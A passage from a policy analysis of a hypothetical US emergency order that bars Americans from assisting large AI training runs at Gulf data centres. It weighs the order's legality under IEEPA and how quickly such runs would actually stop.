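> **3. Assistance.** No US person, wherever located, may approve, finance, facilitate or service training by a foreign person that clause 2 would forbid if a US person did it.
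>
> **4. Licence.** US persons may do what is necessary to shut down a covered training run safely within 72 hours. They may also continue work that protects people, equipment or model weights.

At its projected size, the first Stargate UAE cluster would take about 11 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Clause 2 contains the primary prohibition that clause 3 depends on.

### Does the threat come from abroad?

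IEEPA requires a threat with a foreign source, which is easy to show if an Emirati company is training the model. It is harder to show if the developer is American, because its executives probably chose the site, wrote the code and could stop the run from the United States. A president who feared the model itself would have trouble explaining why the threat was foreign, since the same model would be just as dangerous if it were trained in Texas.

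Clause 1 avoids this problem by relying on what foreigners might do with the model, and there is good precedent for that. Del Terzo (2026) recounts in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* that presidents ran export controls under IEEPA for 17 years after an earlier export control statute expired in 2001. The declared threat was foreigners' access to American goods and technology, even though American companies were the sellers.

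Courts rarely question such findings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025), one federal judge held that the court "cannot question the President's political decision" to treat foreign access to US technology as an unusual and extraordinary threat. The Supreme Court did not rule on the president's emergency findings in the 2026 tariff case.

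A challenger might do better by arguing that the ban does not address the declared threat. The president may use IEEPA's powers only "to deal with" that threat and not "for any other purpose". In *Yoshida*, a 1975 case about a temporary 10 percent tariff under IEEPA's predecessor, an appeals court required a "reasonable relation" between the measure and the emergency. The Supreme Court gave *Yoshida* little weight in 2026, but the question there was whether the president could impose tariffs at all. IEEPA's own wording still supports a similar test.

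An American developer could use a security audit of the Abu Dhabi site to argue that nobody there could steal its model. The government could reply that an audit would not stop a foreign state from sending soldiers into the building. That reply would probably be enough, unless the president had publicly given a different reason for the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that a company that sued over the 2025 tariffs cited presidential statements as evidence that the declared emergency was not the real motive. A presidential post about bringing data centre jobs home to Ohio could be used against this order in the same way.

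### Whose property does the order regulate?

IEEPA's power over the "use" of foreign property easily covers servers that Emiratis own. The harder cases are sites where Americans own almost everything.

If an American developer owns the chips and rents only the hall, the training run still uses property in which a foreigner has an interest, because the Emirati landlord owns the building and has an interest in the lease. The developer could object that the same reasoning would cover an American who writes a novel in a rented flat in Dubai, but what protects the novelist is IEEPA's exemption for information, not the property requirement. A federal court in Washington pointed out in *Vassiliades v. Blinken* that the president may nullify the exercise of any "right, power, or privilege" with respect to property in which a foreigner has an interest. Permission to run jobs in an Emirati building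 might count as such a right or privilege.

The president would have a stronger argument if Oracle ran the site through an Emirati subsidiary. The subsidiary would normally count as a foreign national, so its interest in its servers and contracts would meet the foreign-interest requirement even if Americans held every share. The foreign status that keeps it outside the definition of a US person would therefore bring its property under the president's authority.

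A foreign investor is the weakest basis for the order. An Abu Dhabi fund with 5 percent of an American developer owns shares, not the developer's computers or weights. Courts read "any interest" broadly, and in 2002 a federal appeals court applied the phrase to an Illinois charity because foreigners were the beneficiaries of its money. But if a small shareholding were enough, the president could regulate most large American companies at home, since foreigners own shares in nearly all of them. Clause 2 avoids the question by requiring foreign ownership at the site.

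A court might still doubt that a ban on an engineer's labour regulates property. In the tariff case, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson read the committee reports behind IEEPA as showing that Congress wanted presidents to be able to freeze or control foreign property transactions, which debugging code does not closely resemble. The government would have to argue that the work is part of using the foreign site, which is easier to show for someone operating the cluster than for someone giving advice by phone. An engineer in Abu Dhabi might also invoke the presumption that US statutes apply only within the country, though it may not help a citizen much under a law about foreign dealings.

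### After the tariff ruling

The Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources* 6–3 on February 20, 2026. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation. The majority said that regulating does not ordinarily include taxing, and that none of the nine verbs in the relevant part of IEEPA gives the president power to raise revenue.

Much of that reasoning helps a ban on services. The majority described the verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and gave "prohibiting transactions" as an example. Justice Elena Kagan combined the nine verbs with the eleven kinds of dealing that follow them and counted 99 possible powers. Tariffs did not fit, she wrote, because the other 98 all impose penalties, restrictions or controls. Clauses 2 and 3 impose restrictions and raise no money. The government can also base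 them on "prevent or prohibit" instead of "regulate".

The ruling does not guarantee that the order would survive. The Court declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports, and it had no reason to consider a ban on technical work. A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which Legion LegalTech raised against the Anthropic order. Chief Justice John Roberts applied the doctrine to the tariffs, partly because no earlier president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs, and he rejected an exception for emergency statutes.

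Roberts also compared the economic stakes with those in earlier cases, one of which involved nearly $50 billion and another "billions of dollars in compliance costs". An order that closed several very large foreign sites to American developers could plausibly reach that range, but one covering a single site for a month probably would not.

Del Terzo thinks the outbound investment rule is vulnerable on similar grounds, because the president has no constitutional power of his own over Americans' foreign investments and nobody had used IEEPA to restrict them in this way before 2023. The constitutional point applies equally to Americans' technical work abroad. The point about precedent applies less well, because presidents have used IEEPA to ban services to Iran since 1995 and to Russia since 2022. But a ban on Americans doing ordinary commercial work in a friendly country would be new.

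The major questions doctrine is less threatening than it looks, because only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of Roberts's opinion. Kagan and two colleagues considered the doctrine unnecessary, and the three dissenters thought it should not apply to foreign affairs. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". But Kagan could still reject a sweeping order without the doctrine, because she also asks whether Congress has ever delegated such a power or would be likely to.

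A ban on assisting training at a few foreign sites would probably survive a legal challenge, but one covering every large training run outside the United States would be much more likely to fail.

### Are weights, code and advice exempt?

Section 1702(b)(3) of IEEPA may be a more serious obstacle. It denies the president the power to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". The exemption covers commercial and non-commercial materials in any format, and its examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs.

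The exemption does not cover exports that the government controls under certain other laws, including the espionage laws. For export controls, this carve-out cites parts of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress repealed when it passed ECRA in 2018. The government would argue that ECRA's controls took their place. A criminal defendant could argue that Congress never said so, and ask the court to resolve the doubt in the defendant's favor.

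The first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, failed because of the exemption. In August 2020 President Trump issued an IEEPA order against the app. The Commerce Department then barred American companies from distributing it through app stores and from providing it with services such as internet hosting. Between September and December, judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions. They found that cutting off the services would at least indirectly restrict the videos and other material users exchanged, despite the government's argument that it was regulating business services, not videos.

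Banning services therefore does not by itself make Clause 3 safe. But unlike TikTok, which exists to carry its users' messages, a training run carries no one's messages while it is under way. The government could reasonably argue that the order restricts the use of computers and affects information only incidentally. The strength of that argument depends on what the American provides.

Model weights could count as information in a new format, but they also resemble a machine part, because people obtain them to run a model, not to read them. OFAC's Iran rules withhold the exemption for information from materials not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal, and half-trained weights fail that test. A finished model that anyone can download has a much better claim to the exemption. Clauses 2 and 3 reduce the risk of conflicting with the exemption because they restrict training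 and don't mention the transfer of weights.

**Code.** Sending the Gulf site a published software library is close to sending it a textbook. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But OFAC would treat a custom fix for one failing training job as a service, because the fix did not exist before the customer asked for it.

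**Research advice.** A published paper is almost certainly exempt, but advice tailored to one customer probably isn't. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer in Pennsylvania who had agreed to supply Iranian companies with software and technology for chemical production. The court accepted OFAC's rule limiting the exemption to materials that already exist, partly out of deference to the agency. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so an AI researcher could bring a new challenge to the rule.

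### When advice is speech

An engineer could also rely on the First Amendment, which limits the president even where IEEPA's exemption does not apply.

In *L.C. v. Trump* (2026), a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., temporarily blocked sanctions on Francesca Albanese, an Italian expert who reports to the United Nations on the Palestinian territories. The administration had sanctioned her under IEEPA for recommending that the International Criminal Court prosecute Israelis and American companies. The judge viewed the sanctions as punishment for an opinion and did not rule on her family's argument about informational materials. He quoted the Supreme Court's statement that "independently advocating for a cause is different from providing a service".

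That distinction favours the government in most AI cases. An American who writes an article urging the UAE to finish the run is advocating, but one who tells the operator why the run keeps failing is providing a service. The quotation comes from a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban training and expert advice for foreign terrorist groups, even when the advice concerned peaceful activities.

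But the government would find it harder to justify restricting what Americans say to an Emirati data centre than what they say to a terrorist group. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also drew on a 2021 New York ruling about an earlier version of the same sanctions. The New York judge had reasoned that a rule depends on the content of speech if it restricts that speech only when it benefits a particular institution. Clause 3 similarly restricts advice only when it helps a covered training run. If a court accepted the comparison, the government would have to show that the ban was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

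A fifth clause could reduce the risk by exempting publication, teaching and conversation that does not concern a particular covered run. The president would give up little by including it, because the Gulf operator can already read public research.

### Three words that need definitions

Even if the order is lawful, a penalty under it could be overturned because of unclear wording, as happened with OFAC's fine against Exxon. The table shows where the order is unclear and how a drafter might fix it.

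| Word | What an engineer might not know | Possible definition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Does it include adjusting a finished model, or using one model to write practice problems for another? | Computation that changes a model's weights or produces data for that purpose, added up over the whole project |
| Service | Is it illegal to repair a cooling system that the training run shares with a hospital's records? | Operating, repairing or programming equipment that the operator has reserved mainly for a covered run |
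| Facilitate | Is it illegal to fix a bug in a public software library that the site uses? | An act that a person knows will help a particular covered run, other than publishing something for everyone |

The definition of training needs to count computation across the whole project because a developer could otherwise divide a run of 10²⁶ operations into two smaller ones. But a technician who replaces failed chips cannot calculate that total and may never see the developer's plans. The Treasury could presume that any job using more than, say, 5,000 chips at a listed site was covered unless the developer certified otherwise, so that the technician could check one number. The presumption would also cover some harmless work, such as a large weather simulation, until someone certified it.

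Precise definitions also make evasion easier. If an order bans "restarting" a job, a manager may call it something else. Vague wording made suppliers to Russia cautious. A president who also wanted that caution could list the clearest offences, such as starting, restarting and debugging a covered run, and keep the general ban on facilitation for civil cases.

### Who gets a licence?

Clause 4 could undermine the rest of the order, because a developer might use the 72 hours to finish as much training as possible and call it a careful shutdown. The licence should require the job to stop almost immediately and allow the remaining time for saving files and revoking passwords.

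The word "necessary" is also unclear. OFAC gave Albanese's family a licence for dealings "ordinarily incident and necessary" to her role as a parent, and the judge could not see how the family was supposed to tell necessary dealings from unnecessary ones. He noted that their lawyers had spent weeks seeking clarification from OFAC about another matter. An engineer with three days could not wait that long and would need a list of permitted tasks.

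Security work is harder to limit. If the president fears that someone will steal the model, it makes little sense to send home the Americans who guard it. But their work also makes the cluster safer to keep using. The licence could allow security work only while the covered run remained stopped, so the operator would lose its American security staff if it resumed training.

Officials would also decide who received individual exceptions, so they could let one developer continue in Abu Dhabi while stopping its competitor, and neither might learn why. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* criticises the second Trump administration for controlling access to goods, money and information outside ordinary rulemaking and rewarding its allies. The article discusses the voluntary framework of June 2026, which invokes no statute, and argues that compulsory licensing would need one.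 IEEPA could provide the statutory authority for training abroad, but that would give officials more of the discretion the article objects to.

Casey and colleagues report that some scholars see IEEPA as a source of unchecked presidential power, while others defend it as a quick way to carry out what Congress wants. That defence is weak here because Congress has not said whether Americans should be free to train models in the UAE. After the TikTok bans failed, Congress passed a specific law in 2024 that could force the app's sale, and the Supreme Court upheld it. A president could use the emergency order for a few weeks while asking Congress for a similar law on training abroad, with published criteria for licences.

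### A published proposal for a narrower order

The closest published proposal targets Chinese laboratories. In February 2026, American developers reported that Chinese competitors were using distillation to copy their models' abilities. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends first putting the three companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. If that failed, the president would declare an IEEPA emergency over foreign misappropriation of American AI and forbid US cloud providers to supply the listed companies with computing power for training. The government could also sanction executives, researchers and engineers who took part in the distillation. As a last resort, it would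 freeze the listed companies' assets and threaten foreign cloud providers that kept serving them.

This order would pass the legal tests more easily than the hypothetical one. The threat is plainly foreign, and the customer's contract supplies the foreign interest. Renting out computers is also harder to describe as exporting information than giving advice is. A cloud company would have to check its customers against a list of names, which is simpler than estimating how much computation a stranger plans to use.

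Companies can evade a list of names. Just Security acknowledges that Chinese technology companies have created unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of a listing, and that laboratories have carried training data to clusters in Southeast Asia. A developer might also evade a list of sites by moving its training run to an unlisted building, so clause 2 should also cover any site that takes over a listed site's work.

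The proposal also would not cover most of the Gulf case. It would not apply to an American or Emirati developer that had not copied anyone's model. If the cluster had a listed Chinese customer, the proposal's ban on cloud providers would bind an American company that rented it out. But without a facilitation clause, the ban might not bind an American engineer with an Emirati employer.

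## Would the training stop? Three kinds of foreign site

Even if the hypothetical order were lawful and nearly every American obeyed it, the training run would stop only if the people left at the site could not keep it going. That depends on how much skilled work a run needs and who else could do it.

### What a run needs, hour by hour and week by week

One of the most detailed public records comes from South Korea, where five organisations trained a 102-billion-parameter language model in late 2025. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) analyses the operating data. Lablup supplied the control plane, Upstage developed the model, SK Telecom ran the cloud service, Nvidia looked after the hardware, and VAST Data, an American company, the storage. The cluster had 504 Nvidia chips in 63 servers, three of which were spares.

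For most of the run, the software saved a checkpoint about every two and a quarter hours. A checkpoint is a copy of the half-trained model, with the settings needed to resume training. The chips work in step, so one faulty chip can halt the whole job, which then restarts from the last checkpoint. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days, and loading a checkpoint typically took 31 minutes.

Software did part of this work automatically, trying to restart the job about every 11 minutes after a failure. It succeeded in 4 of 12 episodes. Manual recovery succeeded one time in eight, though the engineers may have had the harder cases. The automatic retries kept failing when fewer than 60 healthy servers were available, so someone still had to repair or replace the broken ones.

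Larger clusters fail far more often. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that a Meta training job on about 32,000 chips was interrupted 2.3 times a day per 1,000 servers, or about nine times a day in total with eight chips to a server. The job still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training. At 100,000 chips, Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which would leave 44 percent of the time for training. Their redesigned system raises that to 80 percent.

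Meta's automation dealt with most faults. The main exception was chips that produce wrong numbers, sometimes without reporting an error. They caused 37 of the 678 interruptions that Meta classified. Engineers traced the 37 to seven servers, which took from several hours to several days of investigation. At Meta's failure rate, 678 interruptions represent about 74 days of training, so a server with this fault turned up roughly every ten days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a similar estimate from Google, that silent errors occur every week or two during Gemini training.

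Other needs build up over weeks. The Korean model trained first on short texts, then on longer ones in two further stages. A developer can plan such stages in advance, but someone has to decide what to do if the model suddenly gets worse. Broken hardware also accumulates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many of the failures had to be repaired by the vendor.

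The first Stargate UAE cluster might hold about 64,000 chips, if each uses as much power as the ones that Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, plans to install. At Meta's rates, the cluster would have roughly 20 to 50 interruptions a day, most of which software could handle. An 11-day run of 10²⁶ operations might have two faults that need an expert. If every expert left on the first day, the run could continue for several days before it had a fault that software could not fix.

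### A US developer's subsidiary on a US cloud

The easiest training run to stop would be one by an American developer's foreign subsidiary, on computers operated by an American cloud company. No frontier training run in the Gulf is publicly known to fit this description. The nearest example is Amazon's planned group of data centres in Saudi Arabia, a $5.3 billion project due to open in December 2026, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026).

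Suppose a San Francisco developer sets up a Saudi subsidiary and rents chips there. The subsidiary is a foreign person, and so are its Saudi and Indian engineers. But the parent company employs the researchers and wrote the code, and Amazon runs the control plane. Both companies would have to stop. Amazon could end the rental remotely, much as Anthropic switched off two models in an evening. The subsidiary's engineers could lawfully carry on, but they would no longer have access to the chips.

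They would also struggle to find another cluster. Reuters reported in September that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months after attacks damaged two of its data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The run would probably stop within hours, or at the latest when the order's 72-hour licence expired. It might last longer if Amazon had designed the Saudi site so that a local partner could run it alone.

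### A campus leased to American companies

Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, is the leading example of a locally owned campus with American tenants. More may follow, as Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks with companies including Google and Microsoft.

The order would bind OpenAI and Oracle directly, so a run by OpenAI would stop about as quickly as one on Amazon's cloud. A phone call might be enough, since OpenAI says in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that it developed the agreement in close coordination with the US government.

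The difference is that G42 would still have the buildings, the power supply and probably the chips after the Americans left. It could look for a new operator and train a different model, or rent the cluster to a developer from another country.

That would take time, because some problems appear only at full size. When the Korean team first used 60 servers, each start took more than eight hours, a delay that had not appeared in tests on two to four servers. The developer's engineers and the infrastructure, hardware and storage teams had to compare their data to find the cause, and then cut the delay to under eight minutes. A new operator of a cluster more than a hundred times larger would probably need one to three months before it could train efficiently. The order would therefore satisfy a president who feared OpenAI's model, but perhaps not one who feared what the UAE might do with the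 computers.

### A state-backed developer with some American staff

Humain is much less exposed to an order of this kind, because its money and electricity would keep coming after the Americans left. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns it together with the state oil company, which bought 49 percent for $2.6 billion, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). In November 2026 a Saudi state infrastructure fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). Up to $293 million of that pays for chips that use about 25 megawatts. The rest pays for power connections for up to 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

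The chips come from the United States. In October Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity, or about 27,000 chips, with the first due from the fourth quarter (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that an unnamed American customer is to use 50 of those megawatts. The order could stop that customer, as it could stop OpenAI in Abu Dhabi.

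If Humain used the remaining 34 megawatts itself, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about ten weeks at the efficiency assumed for Stargate UAE. A longer run is more vulnerable because more will go wrong before it ends, but it also gives Humain more time to replace people.

A foreign cloud company could replace the American software and engineers that a site had lost. Amsterdam-based Nebius is the first customer at Humain's planned campus in Neom (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026). Construction of the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city, has only just begun (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). Nebius could in principle bring its own software and engineers, but it might not want to because it also does business in the United States.

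The operator in the Gulf case is Emirati. If the developer is Emirati too, the case resembles Humain's. If the developer is American, the order would stop the training run by binding the developer, whoever operated the building.

### How many of the staff are American?

Neither G42 nor Humain appears to publish the citizenship of its technical staff, and no reliable count of Americans seems to exist for Gulf data centres or for AI engineers in general. The nearest comparison is the Wall Street Journal's count of 43 Americans in senior positions at 16 Chinese chip companies, an average of fewer than three per company. Gulf companies recruit more widely abroad, so their numbers could be higher.

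Counting passports would also miss foreigners who are US persons only because they work in the United States, such as an Indian engineer who answers Humain's questions from Nvidia's offices in California.

The jobs Americans hold matter more than their number. Suppose 4 of a site's 40 engineers are American and have to stop work. If all four work routine shifts, their colleagues can cover for them the same week. If they include two of the three people who know how to trace silent errors, the run could lose days each time such an error occurs.

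### What each site could replace

The table applies this reasoning to the three sites. The figures in the second column are published, and those in the last three are estimates. "US" means the input comes mainly from US persons, and the time is how long the site might need to replace that input.

| Input | How often a run needs it (published) | US subsidiary on a US cloud (estimate) | Campus leased to US companies (estimate) | State-backed developer (estimate) |
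|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | At every restart | US; no replacement without a copy | US; no replacement without a copy | Local |
| Control plane | Continuously | US; months, on another cluster | US; 1 to 3 months | Mostly local; days to weeks for any US-run parts |
| Routine fault repair | Every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips (Meta) | US and local; weeks | US and local; weeks | Mostly local and automated; days |
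| Tracing silent errors | Every week or two (Google) | US; weeks | US; weeks | Partly US; 1 to 4 weeks |
| Chip-maker support | 2 to 5 percent of hardware fails each month (IBM) | US; months | US; months | US; months, but spares could cover one run |
| Power | Continuously | Local | Local | Local |
| Payment | No published figure | US; weeks | US; weeks | Local |
| Research decisions | Three planned stages (Korean run) | US; months | US; months | Partly US; days to weeks |
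| **Effect on a run already under way** | | **Stops within hours or days** | **Stops within hours or days** | **Slows, perhaps with pauses of days** |

All three sites get their electricity locally, so the host government could stop any of these runs faster than the president could. If the host agreed with the president, the order would hardly be necessary. The host also has good reason to monitor the electricity supply. At full capacity, the UAE campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

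### Could AI agents do the engineers' work?

AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, could take over some of the missing engineers' work. In *AlphaLab* (2026), a system of agents and ordinary software queued, started and monitored experiments on a cluster without human involvement. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day research campaign in which agents improved a finished model. Only 41 of the agents' 2,611 commands to the system failed, although the computing provider took back three of the four servers during the campaign.

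Agents can also watch for faults. Anthropic engineers quoted in *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) assign a Claude agent to each component of a software system to look for anything strange. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that in early experience on clusters of more than 10,000 chips, agents cut the average time to diagnose a fault from tens of minutes to minutes, though engineers still had to confirm the cause.

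The agents are weakest at that last step. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), an Anthropic reliability engineer describes Claude as superhuman at reading logs but prone to confuse correlation with cause. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested eight leading models on a simulated chip and found that, without help, they spent only 52 percent of computing time on work needed for the answer. Wasting that much time on 64,000 chips would be expensive. A November survey, *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026), found no evidence yet that models can replace infrastructure specialists on their own. Published research on checkpoints and slow machines was especially thin, though laboratories may have better private tools.

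Agents would therefore help most with routine faults, many of which ordinary software already handles. With harder faults, they could let a less experienced local engineer do more of the work that a departed American did. A staff ban is thus weaker than it would have been two years ago, and it will probably weaken further.

Many of these agents come from American companies, so the order might ban them too. Clause 3 forbids US persons to "service" a covered training run, and Anthropic is a US person, although its agent Claude is not. If Humain's engineers asked Claude why a covered run kept failing, Anthropic would be providing technical help from its own servers. That looks like a service under OFAC's reading of similar rules, just as an engineer's custom fix does.

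Anthropic might not know what the questions were about, which would protect it from a criminal charge but not necessarily from a civil fine. A careful drafter would require AI companies to block accounts connected with a listed site and to act on signs of a covered training run, without making them liable for every disguised question. Otherwise the companies might cut off a whole country, as some software suppliers did to Russia.

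Blocking accounts would not remove agents from the site, because Humain could buy access through a reseller or run a downloaded model on its own chips. Running a downloaded model would involve no continuing American service. *ASCEND* (2026), which describes an agent for operating research clusters, says users can swap the underlying model because the site's procedures are stored in separate documents and tools. But all its reported cases used Anthropic's Claude Code, so how well the swap works is untested.

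### If the host government orders people to stay

A Gulf government might tell the staff to ignore the president. It could threaten to cancel work visas, fine the American companies or stop engineers from leaving the country. An American would then face punishment from one government or the other. A foreign order does not automatically excuse a violation of US sanctions, although a person who worked under threat of serious violence could plead duress.

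In 2018 the European Union forbade its firms to comply with renewed US sanctions on Iran. The French company Total still pulled out of its latest Iranian gas project because it could not risk losing access to American finance. OpenAI and Oracle have far more at stake in the United States than Total did, so a similar Emirati order would be unlikely to change their decision.

Individuals in Abu Dhabi are easier to intimidate. But even a government that forced an engineer to come to work would struggle to make them find a subtle fault. The president could also reduce the pressure on Americans there by licensing them to do the minimum their hosts demanded while diplomats negotiated their departure. This would weaken the ban, but it would be better than prosecuting people who had been held hostage.

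### If it seizes the site

The host state could also take over the computers. At Stargate UAE, G42 probably owns the chips already, so a takeover might only require changing the locks and passwords. The state would get working hardware and whatever was on the disks, but it would still need one to three months to build a new control plane and assemble a new team.

It would also put a much larger supply of chips at risk. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that the UAE's 2025 agreement with the United States envisaged imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, the first cluster's estimated 64,000 chips are less than seven weeks' supply. The UAE also depends on the United States for protection. Reuters reported that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

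OpenAI also depends on the UAE. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share of its next financing round, worth $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026). The UAE could put that money at risk without interfering with any servers. Seizure becomes more likely if the Emiratis conclude that the order has already ended the partnership, because they would then have less to lose.

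### If the weights are already there

Anyone continuing an American developer's run would need its latest checkpoint, which is almost certainly stored on site. At each start, the Korean cluster read data from storage at up to 230 gigabytes a second, a rate that is impractical over an ordinary long-distance connection. Each checkpoint took up about 1.2 terabytes, small enough for a single hard drive. A frontier model's checkpoint would be larger, but a few people could still carry it out of the building.

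Sending the Americans home would not solve this problem and could make it worse. Before its staff lost access, the developer would need to delete the checkpoints or encrypt them and hold the keys elsewhere. Clause 4 allows both because it permits work that protects model weights. The first hour of the 72-hour licence is therefore the most important. Encryption helps less against someone who controls the machines while the job is running, because the chips must process the weights unencrypted.

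To finish training from a stolen checkpoint, the new team would also need the training code and data, and enough understanding of both to notice when something had gone wrong. But if the run was 95 percent complete, they might settle for using the model as it was. An order issued late in a run could therefore leave the host with most of what it wanted.

### If foreign engineers take over

Companies outside the US can also do this work. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, kept 9,600 chips doing useful training 97 percent of the time over three months, despite more than 38,000 detected failures. In the Korean project, the model developer, cloud operator and control-plane supplier were all Korean.

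Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, so it could not simply hire ByteDance's engineers. It could recruit from Korea, India or Europe, but even good recruits would need weeks to learn a system they had not built. Experienced teams also struggle with unfamiliar clusters. *ReviveMoE* cites a case in which Meta spent 56 percent of a model's training time dealing with failures.

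At the first two sites, foreign engineers could replace the people but not the company that controls the code. Humain would keep its own code, so foreign engineers could replace most of what it lost. The ban would delay training there by a few days to a month, or less if Humain had prepared. After one such order, every state-backed developer in the region would have a reason to keep Americans out of essential jobs, as Halliburton did in Iran.

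### If the safety and security staff leave first

The Americans who obey a ban most promptly may be the cautious ones, including those who test the model for dangerous abilities or guard its weights. American companies also supply security products. Cisco, for example, is to provide them at Stargate UAE and might have to stop supporting them.

This matters less where the training run stops, because the order can let security staff stay until the model is safely stored. At Humain the run would probably continue, so a licence that allowed security work only while training was paused would leave a half-trained model less protected.

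If the main fear is theft or misuse, it would make sense to license Americans to do security and safety testing at such a site while training continues, provided they do nothing to speed it up. If Americans make up most of the security team but little of the engineering team, it may be better not to issue the order.

### Stopping chips, updates or remote access instead

Egan argues that computing hardware is easier to control than algorithms or expertise because it is physical and comes from a narrow supply chain. A chip ban would not affect an 11-day training run on machines already installed, but it would limit what the host could train the next year, regardless of who worked there. Against Humain, a chip ban would probably achieve much more than a staff ban, but its effect would come later.

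Withholding updates, spare parts and repairs falls between the two. At IBM's failure rates, an unrepaired cluster would lose 1 or 2 percent of its hardware in an 11-day run and 11 to 26 percent in six months. A single defect could do more damage. Meta found that a firmware bug had made some of its storage drives stop accepting new data, and an operator with the same problem would need a fix from the manufacturer.

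Cutting remote access is the fastest of these measures where an American company runs the control plane. It would almost immediately stop a training run on Amazon's Saudi cloud or one by OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. Humain could avoid the cutoff by running the control plane from Riyadh.
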